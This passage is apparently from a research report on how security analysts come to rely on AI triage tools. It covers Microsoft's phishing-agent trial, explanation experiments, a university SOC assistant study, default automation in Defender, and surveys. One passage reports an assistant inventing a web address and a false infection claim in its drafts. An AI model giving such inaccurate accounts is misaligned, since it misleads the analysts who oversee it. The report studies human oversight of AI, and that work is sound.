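The level of reliability made no significant difference within the steady group. People seemed to become about as complacent with software that missed nearly half the malfunctions as with software that missed one in eight. The subgroups were small, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result fits the explanation Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed beforehand, that people form an idea of a machine early on and stop revising it if nothing changes. Analysts could become complacent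 in the same way about a scanner that misses the same share of attacks every week, even if that share is large.

Both versions of the software failed between 12 and 42 times an hour, far more often than a usable security tool would. The researchers suggested that complacency could also be a problem with software that was at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

### Taking over after a breakdown

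Other experiments have varied how much of the job the software does, and a 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 of them. The meta-analysis ranked the systems by degree of automation, which is higher if a system performs more of a task's four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or performs a stage more independently.

Performance tended to be better with more automation as long as the automation worked. The average rank correlation between the two was +0.51, where +1 would mean that performance always rose with the degree of automation. When the automation failed and people had to do the job by hand, the correlation was −0.34, meaning that performance tended to be worse where there had been more automation. People working with more automation also tended to understand less of what was going on.

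The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose the action. The correlations in those experiments were +0.68 and −0.90. However, only two of the six measured how people coped after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks.

Giving a verdict on an alert is analysis, while deciding to isolate a laptop is choosing an action. If these findings carry over to security, analysts who take the tool's diagnosis but choose the response themselves should cope better when the tool goes down. It is very uncertain whether the findings do carry over, because most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis chose its studies reasonably, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace.

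Time spent away from the manual task probably matters as well. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 people alternated ten-minute spells of automated and manual work and showed no lasting loss of performance when they took back control. This is mildly encouraging for teams that regularly switch off their automation for practice, but an analyst might go months, rather than ten minutes, without triaging a type of alert.

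### Microsoft's trial with phishing emails

None of those participants were security analysts. Bono (2025) tested 167 analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Employees report suspicious emails to their security team, and the agent decides which ones are phishing, meaning attempts to trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening something harmful. It gives a short written explanation with each verdict.

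The 93 emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified them all correctly. Bono needed errors to test the analysts with, so he created ten false negatives and five false positives. For each false negative, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. He made the false positives in much the same way.

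Each analyst worked through 25 emails, with no going back. Twenty were harmless and five malicious, and the agent's verdict was wrong on one of each. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the five emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
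- The "blind" group (59) had the same ordering as the aware group but did not know that an AI was involved.

Participants who made an honest attempt earned $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy. They received four points for each malicious email they identified correctly and one point for each harmless one. Bono excluded another 13 people who scored below 40%, which was worse than guessing.

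In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. Bono had the aware group review every email, then combined the analysts' answers on the emails the agent had labeled malicious with the agent's verdicts on the others to calculate how the product's arrangement would have performed.

With the agent's help, analysts identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and their F1 score rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

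Both figures assume that the agent gets every email right, as it did on the original 93. Microsoft had not yet put the agent on general sale, and the company's internal measurements on larger samples showed precision and recall closer to 80%. At that accuracy, the improvement in F1 shrinks to 48%, and analysts find 5.0 times as many malicious emails per minute, or 3.1 times as many if a fifth of the emails are malicious.

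Bono used the blind group to find out where the gain in speed came from. About 83% came from removing most of the harmless emails from the queue, and the other 17% from showing analysts the verdicts and explanations. This is plausible because only about one email in eight in the original set was malicious. Analysts who no longer have to open most of the harmless emails will find attacks much faster, even if they are no better at recognising them.

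The evidence that this speed doesn't reduce protection is weaker. Average recall was 0.70 with an agent that was 80% accurate, compared with 0.79 in the control group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono puts the difference at 4 percentage points, finds that it is not statistically significant, and concludes that the gains don't reduce protection. But a trial this small could easily miss a real loss. The trial also set out to test whether recall would stay within a narrow band of manual work, for example 3 points either way, and the 4-point estimate falls outside that range.

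### Careful with "malicious" verdicts, lenient with "benign" ones

The aware group's answers on the full queue give the best available evidence of how professional analysts react to an AI verdict.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' answer | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
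| Harmless, correctly called benign | Benign | 86% | 65% |
| Attack, wrongly called benign | Benign | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows that analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, while control analysts who saw the same kind of email without a verdict missed 17%. Each analyst saw only one planted false negative, so the percentages are based on 56 and 52 answers. A simple margin of error puts the true difference between about 12 and 46 percentage points, which makes it hard to attribute to chance.

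In the first two rows, by contrast, seeing a "malicious" verdict made analysts only slightly more likely to agree with it, and neither difference was significant. They also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did. Bono concludes that they were not rubber-stamping these verdicts, and the extra time supports him. But the extra time may not have helped much. The aware analysts knew that one in five "malicious" verdicts was wrong, yet they still confirmed about half of the planted false positives, as the control group did. The margin of error on that comparison runs from about 13 points fewer than the control group to 25 points more, so the trial can't rule out a fair amount of deference to "malicious" verdicts.

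Bono's table labels these times as seconds per email, but they must be minutes. The aware group's times are 2.8 for malicious emails and 1.8 for harmless ones, and nobody could open a folder of screenshots and files, read them and reach a decision in two seconds. The table also gives 50.5 for the full set, which is close to the total of 50 for five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8, so the whole queue took about 50 minutes.

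Not all of the leniency towards "benign" verdicts was a mistake. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Its usual measure of the former is

*d′* = *z*(share of attacks flagged) − *z*(share of harmless emails flagged)

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Among the emails that the agent called benign in the aware group's queue, the control group's rates were 83% and 35%, which gives a *d′* of 1.34. The aware group's rates were 54% and 14%, which gives 1.18. These are close. The verdict seems to have done little to the analysts' ability to recognise phishing. It mainly made them want more evidence before they called an email malicious.

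They had good reason to want more. The trial gave four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email, so answering "malicious" gives a better expected score only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. When the agent has called an email benign, that chance is 5% before the analyst weighs any other evidence. Under this scoring, a sensible analyst should let some attacks through. Letting the same attacks through would be over-reliance in a security team that loses far more from a missed attack than from a false alarm, and such a team should be stricter.

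The order of the emails may also have contributed to the extra misses. In the aware group, the wrongly cleared attack always came in the last 20 emails, surrounded by harmless ones, while in the control group it could appear anywhere. Some of the misses might therefore come from boredom or expectation rather than the verdict. The blind group had the same ordering without the verdicts, so its answers would show whether the order mattered, but Bono's table of responses compares only the other two groups.

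### Whether people should read the "benign" emails

Bono argues that the high miss rate is a reason not to have analysts review emails the agent has judged "benign". If they mostly agree with those verdicts anyway, having them read the emails brings little benefit, so the agent might as well close them. He writes that this arrangement "strikes an optimal balance between productivity and protection", a claim that can be checked against the trial's own figures.

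Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and about 119 are malicious, based on the 11.88% rate Bono gives for real reports. An agent with 80% precision and 80% recall labels about 119 emails malicious, 95 of them correctly. It labels the other 881 benign, although 24 of them are malicious.

Analysts who see the verdicts miss 46% of such attacks, so they would catch about 13 by reading all 881 emails. This would take about 26 hours at 1.8 minutes per email, or two hours per attack caught. They would also flag about 120 harmless emails.

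Another option is to hide the AI's verdict from analysts. If they then performed like the control group, they would catch about 20 of the 24 attacks in 35 hours, but wrongly flag about 300 harmless emails. The table compares the options, with rounded figures.

| Arrangement | Hours of work | Attacks found (of 119) | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts read everything, no AI | 39 | 94 | 308 |
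| Analysts read only "malicious" verdicts | 5 | 84 | 13 |
| Analysts read everything, verdicts shown | 32 | 96 | 133 |
| Analysts read everything, "benign" verdicts hidden | 40 | 103 | 313 |

Bono is right that analysts should review the "malicious" emails first. These yield about 16 attacks per hour of review, compared with one every two hours for the rest, so a team with only five hours should use them on the "malicious" emails.

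The other emails may still be worth reading. At the rate used earlier, $20 for ten minutes of an analyst's time, 26 hours cost about $3,200, or $250 for each attack caught. Following up the 120 extra false alarms at $20 each raises that to about $430. The review is therefore worth paying for if a missed phishing email costs the company more than $430 on average. Many such emails do no damage, particularly when the person who reported one is already suspicious of it. But colleagues may have received the same message, and a single stolen password can cost far more than $430.

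That means one in every 37 emails the agent calls benign would be an attack. If a missed attack loses $50,000, as in the earlier illustrative example, a team should close alerts unread only if fewer than one in 2,500 is an attack. To reach that level here, the agent would need a recall of about 99.7%. It would meet this standard if it were as good as it looked on the 93 emails, but catching all 11 malicious emails is also compatible with a recall as low as 76%.

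In the table, hiding the verdicts takes about as long as working without AI and finds nine more attacks, but this calculation is optimistic. A fifth of the control group's emails were malicious, while under 3% of the emails reviewed with hidden verdicts would be, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Analysts would also soon guess what kind of emails they were reading, unless someone mixed in a good number of real attacks. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that showing reviewers the verdict they are supposed to check makes them much worse at catching attacks the AI missed.

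### First impressions and confident wording

Bono told analysts how accurate the agent was. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how people form a view of a tool when they have to learn its accuracy from experience. Participants worked in a simulated SOC, where an AI tool recommended a priority and severity for alerts one at a time. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some were clearly attacks, and others were borderline or misleading. The tool was sometimes wrong. Participants had to explain their reasoning aloud from time to time.

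People who saw a series of correct recommendations early on often began to accept later ones almost automatically. They decided faster, disagreed with the tool less and less, and described their decisions as "obvious". People who saw an early error tended to stay sceptical for the rest of the session, checking recommendations by hand and often overruling the tool even when it was performing well. People usually stayed in whichever pattern they had settled into. A serious failure could change their mind, but gradual improvements in accuracy seldom did.

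Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation worded assertively than one with hedges, and some mentioned the tool's tone when they justified their decision. They started accepting recommendations automatically sooner after a series of confident ones, and later when the tool varied in how confident it sounded. Similarly, people in the flight simulations stayed more alert when the software was less uniform.

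This is close to the situation of a team with a new product, but the evidence is weak. Malamas and Koutras give no sample size or effect sizes, and not all the participants were security analysts. They also write that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same behaviour from the tool. Everyone should then have met the same early errors, so it is unclear how some people could have had a good start and others a bad one.

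Participants who spotted an early error may have already been more suspicious, which would also have made them more likely to overrule the tool later. To separate this explanation from a causal effect of spotting the error, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to see either an early error or an early run of correct results. Until someone does, the causal effect is a plausible hypothesis, consistent with Lee and See's account of how initial trust reinforces itself.

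### Explanations and over-reliance

Recent experiments have found that an AI's explanations can help people catch its errors but can also make a wrong verdict more persuasive. Many designers hope for the first effect, because an analyst who can see why the tool reached its verdict should be able to spot bad reasoning.

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to check an AI's verdicts on 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones' communications. The AI was wrong on six. One group saw only the verdict. A second also had a dashboard showing which measurements had driven the verdict and what would have changed it. A third could get the same analyses by asking a chatbot, which answered in ordinary prose. The experimenters deliberately included cases where the AI was confident and wrong, or hesitant and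 right. They recorded each person's decision before and after they used the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final decision was correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations made people more accurate overall, but the groups that received them scored only slightly above the 70% they would have got by accepting every verdict. They gained mainly by agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right, and with a worse AI the same habit would have made them less accurate.

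The last row shows an alarming fall, with chatbot users keeping their answer only 11% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. But this figure is based on only a handful of decisions per person, because the AI gave just six wrong verdicts and the measure counts only those a participant had first judged correctly. The other averages imply a smaller effect. If each decision was to accept or reject the verdict, people accepted about 70% of the wrong verdicts with no explanation, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the chatbot. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Both suggest that the chatbot is the riskier interface, even though participants rated their trust in it almost the same as in the dashboard (4.23 and 4.20).

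The participants all had some experience with AI, but Nguyen and colleagues do not describe them as security analysts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) included 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Each participant triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. Accuracy was 65% when the tool showed only its confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, and 78% with a "counterfactual", a statement of what would have changed the recommendation. It was 82% when the tool showed its confidence and participants could open the rationale underneath.

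Prose was the quickest to use, at 16.7 seconds an alert, while counterfactuals took 21.2 seconds and felt the most demanding. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically. This matches the chatbot result and suggests that good explanations help partly by requiring effort from the people who use them.

Rajhans's results can't show that explanations reduce over-reliance, because every participant received some kind of explanation. The results also don't separate the alerts the AI got wrong from those it got right. The paper reports higher "trust calibration" for the combined style, but the measure is a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, which doesn't assess whether the system deserves that trust.

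An experiment outside security suggests why explanations can both reduce and increase reliance on wrong AI advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of each recommendation. Explanations made the AI more transparent, which directly reduced how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led people to place more of the responsibility on it, and both of these made such switches more frequent. Explanations had no comparable effect on how often people accepted correct advice. Analysts in a SOC might be slower to hand over responsibility, since managers may later ask who closed an alert, but nobody in these experiments faced that question.

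The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Alert queues can create the same bias if analysts can agree with a click but must do more work to disagree. Making disagreement easier might help more than improving the AI's explanations, although none of these experiments tested that in a SOC.

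### Rare errors and hard ones

The tools in these experiments were wrong far more often than a team would tolerate from a product that closes alerts by itself. Bono's agent was wrong on two emails in 25, and the drone detector on six alerts in 20. Experimenters have little choice, because if an agent made one mistake in every 1,000 emails, an analyst would need more than 30 hours to see one. Bainbridge's point that it is hard to watch for rare events suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than they did in an hour when they were expecting them.

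Planted errors also differ from natural ones. Bono's false negatives were attacks that the agent had recognised, with the verdict switched afterwards. Most were apparently not very hard to spot, since the control group caught 83% of them. Attacks that an agent really misses are more likely to look harmless to people too. If so, reviewers would catch a smaller share of them than in the trial, with or without seeing a verdict, and each attack caught in the "benign" pile would take more review work.

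Some natural errors may be easier to catch than those in Bono's experiment, because the explanation reveals them. Bono made sure that his fake explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails, but a real agent's explanations have no such safeguard. In the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an AI assistant claimed there was an infection based on a link in the alert's documentation, and an analyst rejected the claim.

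None of the security experiments lasted long enough to show reliance building up over months. Malamas and Koutras saw each participant for one session, and Bono's analysts worked with the agent for less than an hour after reading how accurate it was. Those analysts' leniency towards "benign" verdicts was a response to the stated accuracy and to the verdict on the screen. An analyst who has seen the same agent clear thousands of emails without visible harm might be more lenient.

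## What teams do with deployed tools, and what they say in surveys

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes how several analysts at one university's SOC came to depend on an AI assistant within about four months. Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida worked regular shifts there as Tier 1 analysts for 14 months and built the assistant to take over the dullest part of the job.

To collect evidence on a typical alert, an analyst had to check the reputation of an outside address, search the logs for the internal address that had contacted it, work out which device was using that internal address at the time, and find the device's owner. Each step meant copying something from one browser tab into another. The assistant, an agent built on a language model, ran these searches and drafted the report that an analyst files to close a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert). Each draft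 included a verdict and a recommendation, and analysts could file it, edit it or ignore it.

Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed. Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%. Measuring reliance by the amount of AI-written text in the reports would have overestimated how often analysts followed the AI's judgement.

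On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the assistant no further messages after the opening request. They usually either filed the assistant's draft with few changes or rewrote much of it, and 59 of the final reports matched the draft's text by at least 95%.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
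| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts made the verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on two. They never overturned a "benign" verdict. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial were also lenient towards "benign" verdicts, but in this study there may have been no errors to correct. Even if the assistant got 5% of its "benign" verdicts wrong on average, there would be a 14% chance that all 38 were right. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show whether the assistant was good or the reviewers had stopped looking for missed attacks.

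Many of the changes came from local knowledge. Of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned a free Cloudflare service that lets people reach a machine inside a private network from outside. Attackers use it to control malicious code, but students also use it for their own projects. The analysts knew it was common on their campus, but the assistant didn't have that information. The analysts were probably right about most of these tickets, though an intruder using the same service would have had a good chance of being dismissed as a student.

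### Why screenshots changed adoption

For the first four weeks, analysts hardly used the assistant. It presented its search results as text, which they would not accept even though it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers noticed that analysts always attached screenshots of their sources to their own reports, and in late May made the assistant do the same. Whenever it queried a service, a separate program opened the matching web page and saved a screenshot.

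Use then rose sharply. Over the last four weeks of the study's records, analysts ran 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the assistant, peaking at 65.4% in one week. They kept at least some of the assistant's screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets that followed the change.

Analysts could now check the assistant's work much faster, although it was no more accurate than before. A language model can generate a fake search result that looks just like a real one, so an analyst reading text has to repeat the search to be sure. This model could produce only text, so a screenshot of a reputation service's page had to come from the page itself, and the analyst could confirm the result by looking at it.

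Being able to check a tool easily is a better reason to rely on it than habit. But a screenshot proves only what a source displayed, and the search may have been irrelevant. The assistant's false claim of an infection, mentioned earlier, was based on a real search for a malicious file linked in the alert's documentation, so a screenshot of that search would have been genuine.

Screenshots also can't show which searches the assistant should have run but didn't. On 12 tickets, the assistant's searches came back empty, and analysts filled in the missing device, user or other detail by hand. Those gaps are easy to see because the report needs a name there, but if the assistant skipped a search that nobody expected, the report would have no blank to fill.

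There is some evidence that screenshots caused the change, but it is weak. The typical overlap between draft and final report rose from 50% to 96.7%, but only three tickets came before the change. The four weeks in which analysts barely used the assistant are stronger evidence, but the analysts also had longer to get used to it afterwards, and its builders were working alongside them and improving it.

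### Analysts' own instructions

Analysts could also rewrite the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that set how it ordered its searches, when it dropped a line of inquiry, and how it laid out its report. They reused more of the drafts written under their own instructions.

| Instructions in use | Tickets | Median overlap between draft and final report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
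| Default with a revised layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers conclude that analysts became more comfortable trusting the assistant as they shaped its behaviour. That may be true, but layout may explain much of the difference. The revised default (middle row) changed only the layout, and overlap was nearly as high as with analysts' own instructions. People are more likely to keep text that already looks the way they want. The analysts who wrote instructions were probably also the keenest users.

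Personal instructions can also make the assistant less useful as a second opinion. If an analyst tells it to stop investigating once the traffic has an innocent explanation, it will stop where the analyst would have stopped. That saves time, but the two will tend to miss the same attacks.

### What read-only access prevented

The assistant could search systems and retrieve records but could not make changes such as isolating a device, disabling an account or closing a ticket. A failed investigation therefore took up some of the analyst's time but did no direct damage.

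This restriction mattered because analysts rejected many of the assistant's recommendations. On 34 of the 108 tickets, they replaced its proposed action with "no action", only twice because somebody had already done what it proposed. If the assistant had been able to carry out its own recommendations, it could have taken up to 32 actions that analysts thought unnecessary. Some of the recommendations were only to investigate further, so fewer machines than that would have been wrongly blocked or isolated.

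Read-only access does not give the same protection against a false negative. If the assistant labels an attack benign and the analyst agrees, the attacker stays on the network, as would happen if the software had closed the ticket itself.

The researchers also checked the assistant's claims against its search results and found one invention in the 108 tickets, a web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search. The address looked convincing because it matched the pattern the alert was about, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it had come from. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. This is only one catch, but the comparison shows that analysts were not passing large numbers of invented facts.

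### How far the study goes

By the final weeks, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", meaning the assistant. When it was offline for maintenance, the three heaviest users asked when it would be back. These remarks are some of the clearest evidence of growing reliance in a working SOC, though they don't show that the reliance was excessive.

The same three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. They reported that the assistant saved them time, and the researchers estimate the saving at 30% to 50%. One analyst took a median of 9.9 minutes per ticket and had estimated 10 to 20 minutes for manual work. Another took 7.6 minutes and had estimated about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes and had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, both done manually. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look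 slower than it was. But the analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked those it would handle well.

The conditions also favoured careful use. Managers gave access only to people with at least six months' experience in the SOC, to reduce the risk that they would miss the assistant's errors. Management had not formally approved the tool, so analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers accept that trust might change once an organisation officially adopts such a system.

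### What analysts ask a chatbot

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier set of logs, containing 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered for a pilot of the general chatbot, which wasn't built into their work. They could use it for any work task, as long as they didn't give it confidential data.

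About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically what a line of code found on a customer's computer would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as "make this better". Analysts requested a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the chatbot to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves.

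The 4% figure probably understates how much the chatbot influenced verdicts. Besides explaining commands, it often pointed out suspicious behaviour or inferred what a command was for. An analyst who asks what a command does and reads that it installs a routine update has in effect received a verdict without asking for one. Analysts may also have avoided asking for verdicts because the chatbot had no access to the company's systems, which made it hard for it to judge a whole alert. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether its answers were right or whether analysts checked them.

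Use of the chatbot grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024. However, a small group accounted for most of this growth, and one analyst alone sent about 600 queries. Thirteen analysts stopped using it within a month or two. The logs show no sign of frustration for nine of them, but one analyst stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another stopped right after the chatbot refused a request. Two longer-term users kept using it after apparent errors. These cases are loosely consistent with Lee and See's account of how an early failure can lead to disuse, but two or three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

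These logs also record analysts' use of a model that is now more than three years old. Analysts may well ask for verdicts more often if an agent can search the SOC's own systems. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, has planned a follow-up with two years of data.

### Automation switched on by default

The analysts in both studies chose to use AI, but customers of large security vendors often start relying on automation because the product comes with it switched on or the vendor switches it on later.

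Microsoft's Defender software can investigate an alert on a device and remediate the problem, for instance by quarantining a file or stopping a program. The default setting originally required an administrator to approve every remediation. In January 2021, a Microsoft employee announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021) that customers who had opted into preview features would move to full automation on 16 February. They could change the setting back, and any automation levels they had already set for particular device groups would not change. New customers already had full automation by default.

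Microsoft's reasons were that its malware detection had become more accurate, that administrators could now undo remediations on one device or across the organisation, and that attacks could spread while an action waited for approval. It also cited the fact that organisations with full automation had 40% more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than those with lower levels of automation.

The argument about delay is the best supported. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, an action that nobody approves expires after seven days, as if someone had rejected it. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) suggests that some older customers may have spent years letting proposed remediations expire this way. Everywan sells managed security, so it has an interest in raising this worry, but the mechanism is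 simple enough, since a remediation that needs approval won't run if nobody checks the queue.

The 40% figure is harder to interpret because Microsoft does not say whether the two groups of customers were comparable. Organisations that chose full automation may have had more devices or more infections. If both groups had faced the same malware, those with less automation would have left at least 29% of it in place. The figure also counts only malware, not harmless files the software removed by mistake. Microsoft's documentation describes full automation as "reliable, efficient, and safe" without giving an error rate.

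On 16 August 2020, Defender's default for new customers changed from requiring manual approval of remediations to carrying them out automatically. A company that signed up that July would therefore rely on the software less than one that signed up in September, if neither changed the settings or joined the previews. Even if their analysts had the same views of Defender and the same experience with it, the companies would differ in reliance solely because of when they signed up.

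Microsoft has since extended its defaults to closing alerts, switching on built-in rules from 18 February 2026 that resolve some alerts and reclassify others as records of behaviour. The reclassified alerts stay out of the open queue and don't create incidents, though analysts can still search for them. Administrators can see the rules and turn them off, but those who missed the notice never decided to let software remove alerts from the queue.

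In September 2026, Microsoft also stopped customers from manually starting Defender's automated investigations of devices. According to its *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), detection and response now run automatically within the antivirus software, to "lift the onus of protection from customers". Most customers did not need to do anything. Analysts who used the feature must run a full antivirus scan instead. Everywan points out that this scan looks for malicious files on one machine, whereas the old investigation could follow a suspicious file to others. Microsoft also warns that the change may affect monitoring and reporting, because these investigations no longer appear as a separate type.

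### Whether analysts lose their skills

Bainbridge's worry about fading skills now appears in writing about security. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that AI will take over the basic work that trains junior staff, but it supports its warning about lost skills with studies from other fields such as medicine. No published study seems to have measured security analysts' skills before and after their team adopted AI.

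The university study offers a little evidence on both how the assistant could help analysts' skills and how it could harm them. One analyst said the assistant took away "boring procedural tasks" and left more time to examine a ticket in depth, which might improve skills. But everyone with access had first spent at least six months doing the work by hand. A student who used the assistant from the first day might never learn which searches to run, or notice when one was missing.

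In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without software assistance, before and after the centres introduced software that points out suspicious spots on the video. In a colonoscopy, a camera examines the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

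The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes could explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of growths found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if doctors had become worse at seeing growths. A separate randomised trial had found no benefit from this type of software, so it is less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it.

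Security managers can't use the Polish result to estimate how much skill their own analysts would lose, because it concerns spotting a shape on a screen, and an analyst's work involves more searching and reasoning. But if experienced specialists can really lose skill within three months, a SOC should not assume that its senior staff are immune.

### What security staff say about trust

Surveys reach far more teams than field studies do, though security companies pay for most of them. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, sponsored by the company Backslash Security. Only 10% were SOC analysts. 78% of respondents said their organisation was using AI in its security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. The survey was of people whose organisations were using AI or planning to,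 so the 78% is not an adoption rate for organisations in general. Bromiley also reports that 4% had no plans to adopt AI, which seems inconsistent with that description of the sample.

In the same survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The increase may reflect wider use rather than worse tools. If both figures are shares of all respondents and only users could report a shortcoming, the proportion of users reporting one fell from 90% to about 81%.

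SANS also asked how many times in the past year an AI security tool had given guidance that "led your team in the wrong direction". Of the respondents, 32% answered "never", 23% one to five times, 20% six to ten times, and 22% more than ten times. Teams can count only the errors they notice, so "never" could mean that the tool gave no bad guidance or that nobody checked. Only 25% said they tracked recall. Teams that examine their tools closely may well report more bad guidance than teams that accept the guidance without checking it.

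For every task listed, fewer than half of respondents expressed confidence in AI decisions made "without human interaction". The share was 49% for classifying threats, 37% for both triage and incident response, and 30% for confirming that a threat was real. The question asked "how confident" people were but had them tick every task that applied, so the percentages don't distinguish complete confidence from a little.

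Executives reported more trust in AI than analysts did in a survey commissioned by Exabeam (2025), which sells AI for security operations. Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 cybersecurity professionals in 17 countries in February and March 2025 and found that 29% of teams trusted AI to act on its own, but only 10% of analysts did. Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously* gives the figure for executives as 38%. In addition, 71% of executives thought AI had significantly improved productivity, compared with 22% of analysts.

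Exabeam's announcement does not give the exact question about autonomous action or the number of analysts who answered it, and the survey did not define AI. The gap is still large enough to take seriously. It also suits Exabeam's commercial interests, because the company presents AI agents as the remedy for tools that need constant supervision.

In a more recent survey of 500 people, conducted by the research firm Omdia for Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 97% reported positive outcomes from AI, but 41% were worried about over-reliance. Rapid7 describes over-reliance as teams deferring to AI where an experienced analyst would have caught something it missed. These are mostly managers' views of other people's work, since 41% of respondents were heads of security and 40% were security operations managers. Only 3% were threat hunters or incident responders, so Rapid7's claim that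 "frontline SOC teams" are confident in AI is based on very few frontline staff.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners in a range of roles. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat information, but a majority rejected them for central decisions, including detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was one of their main concerns. This resembles the pattern in eSentire's logs, where analysts mostly wanted help with reading and writing.

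### Why stated trust differs from reliance

Only 10% of analysts say they trust AI to act alone, yet much security software does so, partly because analysts seldom make that decision. Executives buy the products, and administrators choose the settings or leave the vendor's defaults in place. An analyst can truthfully say they don't trust AI to act alone and still work a night shift in which Defender quarantines files and resolves alerts without asking anyone.

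Staffing cuts can also leave analysts relying on software they don't trust. In Exabeam's survey, 37% of respondents reported workforce reductions tied to automation. The survey does not show which jobs were cut, but it makes the earlier argument about such cuts less speculative.

Some staff rely on AI without any official arrangement, which makes managers' answers less informative. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. In the SANS survey on AI, 39% of respondents described their organisation's use of generative AI for security as informal, with no policy. A manager in such a team may sincerely report that people make all the decisions, but not know how many started from a chatbot's answer.

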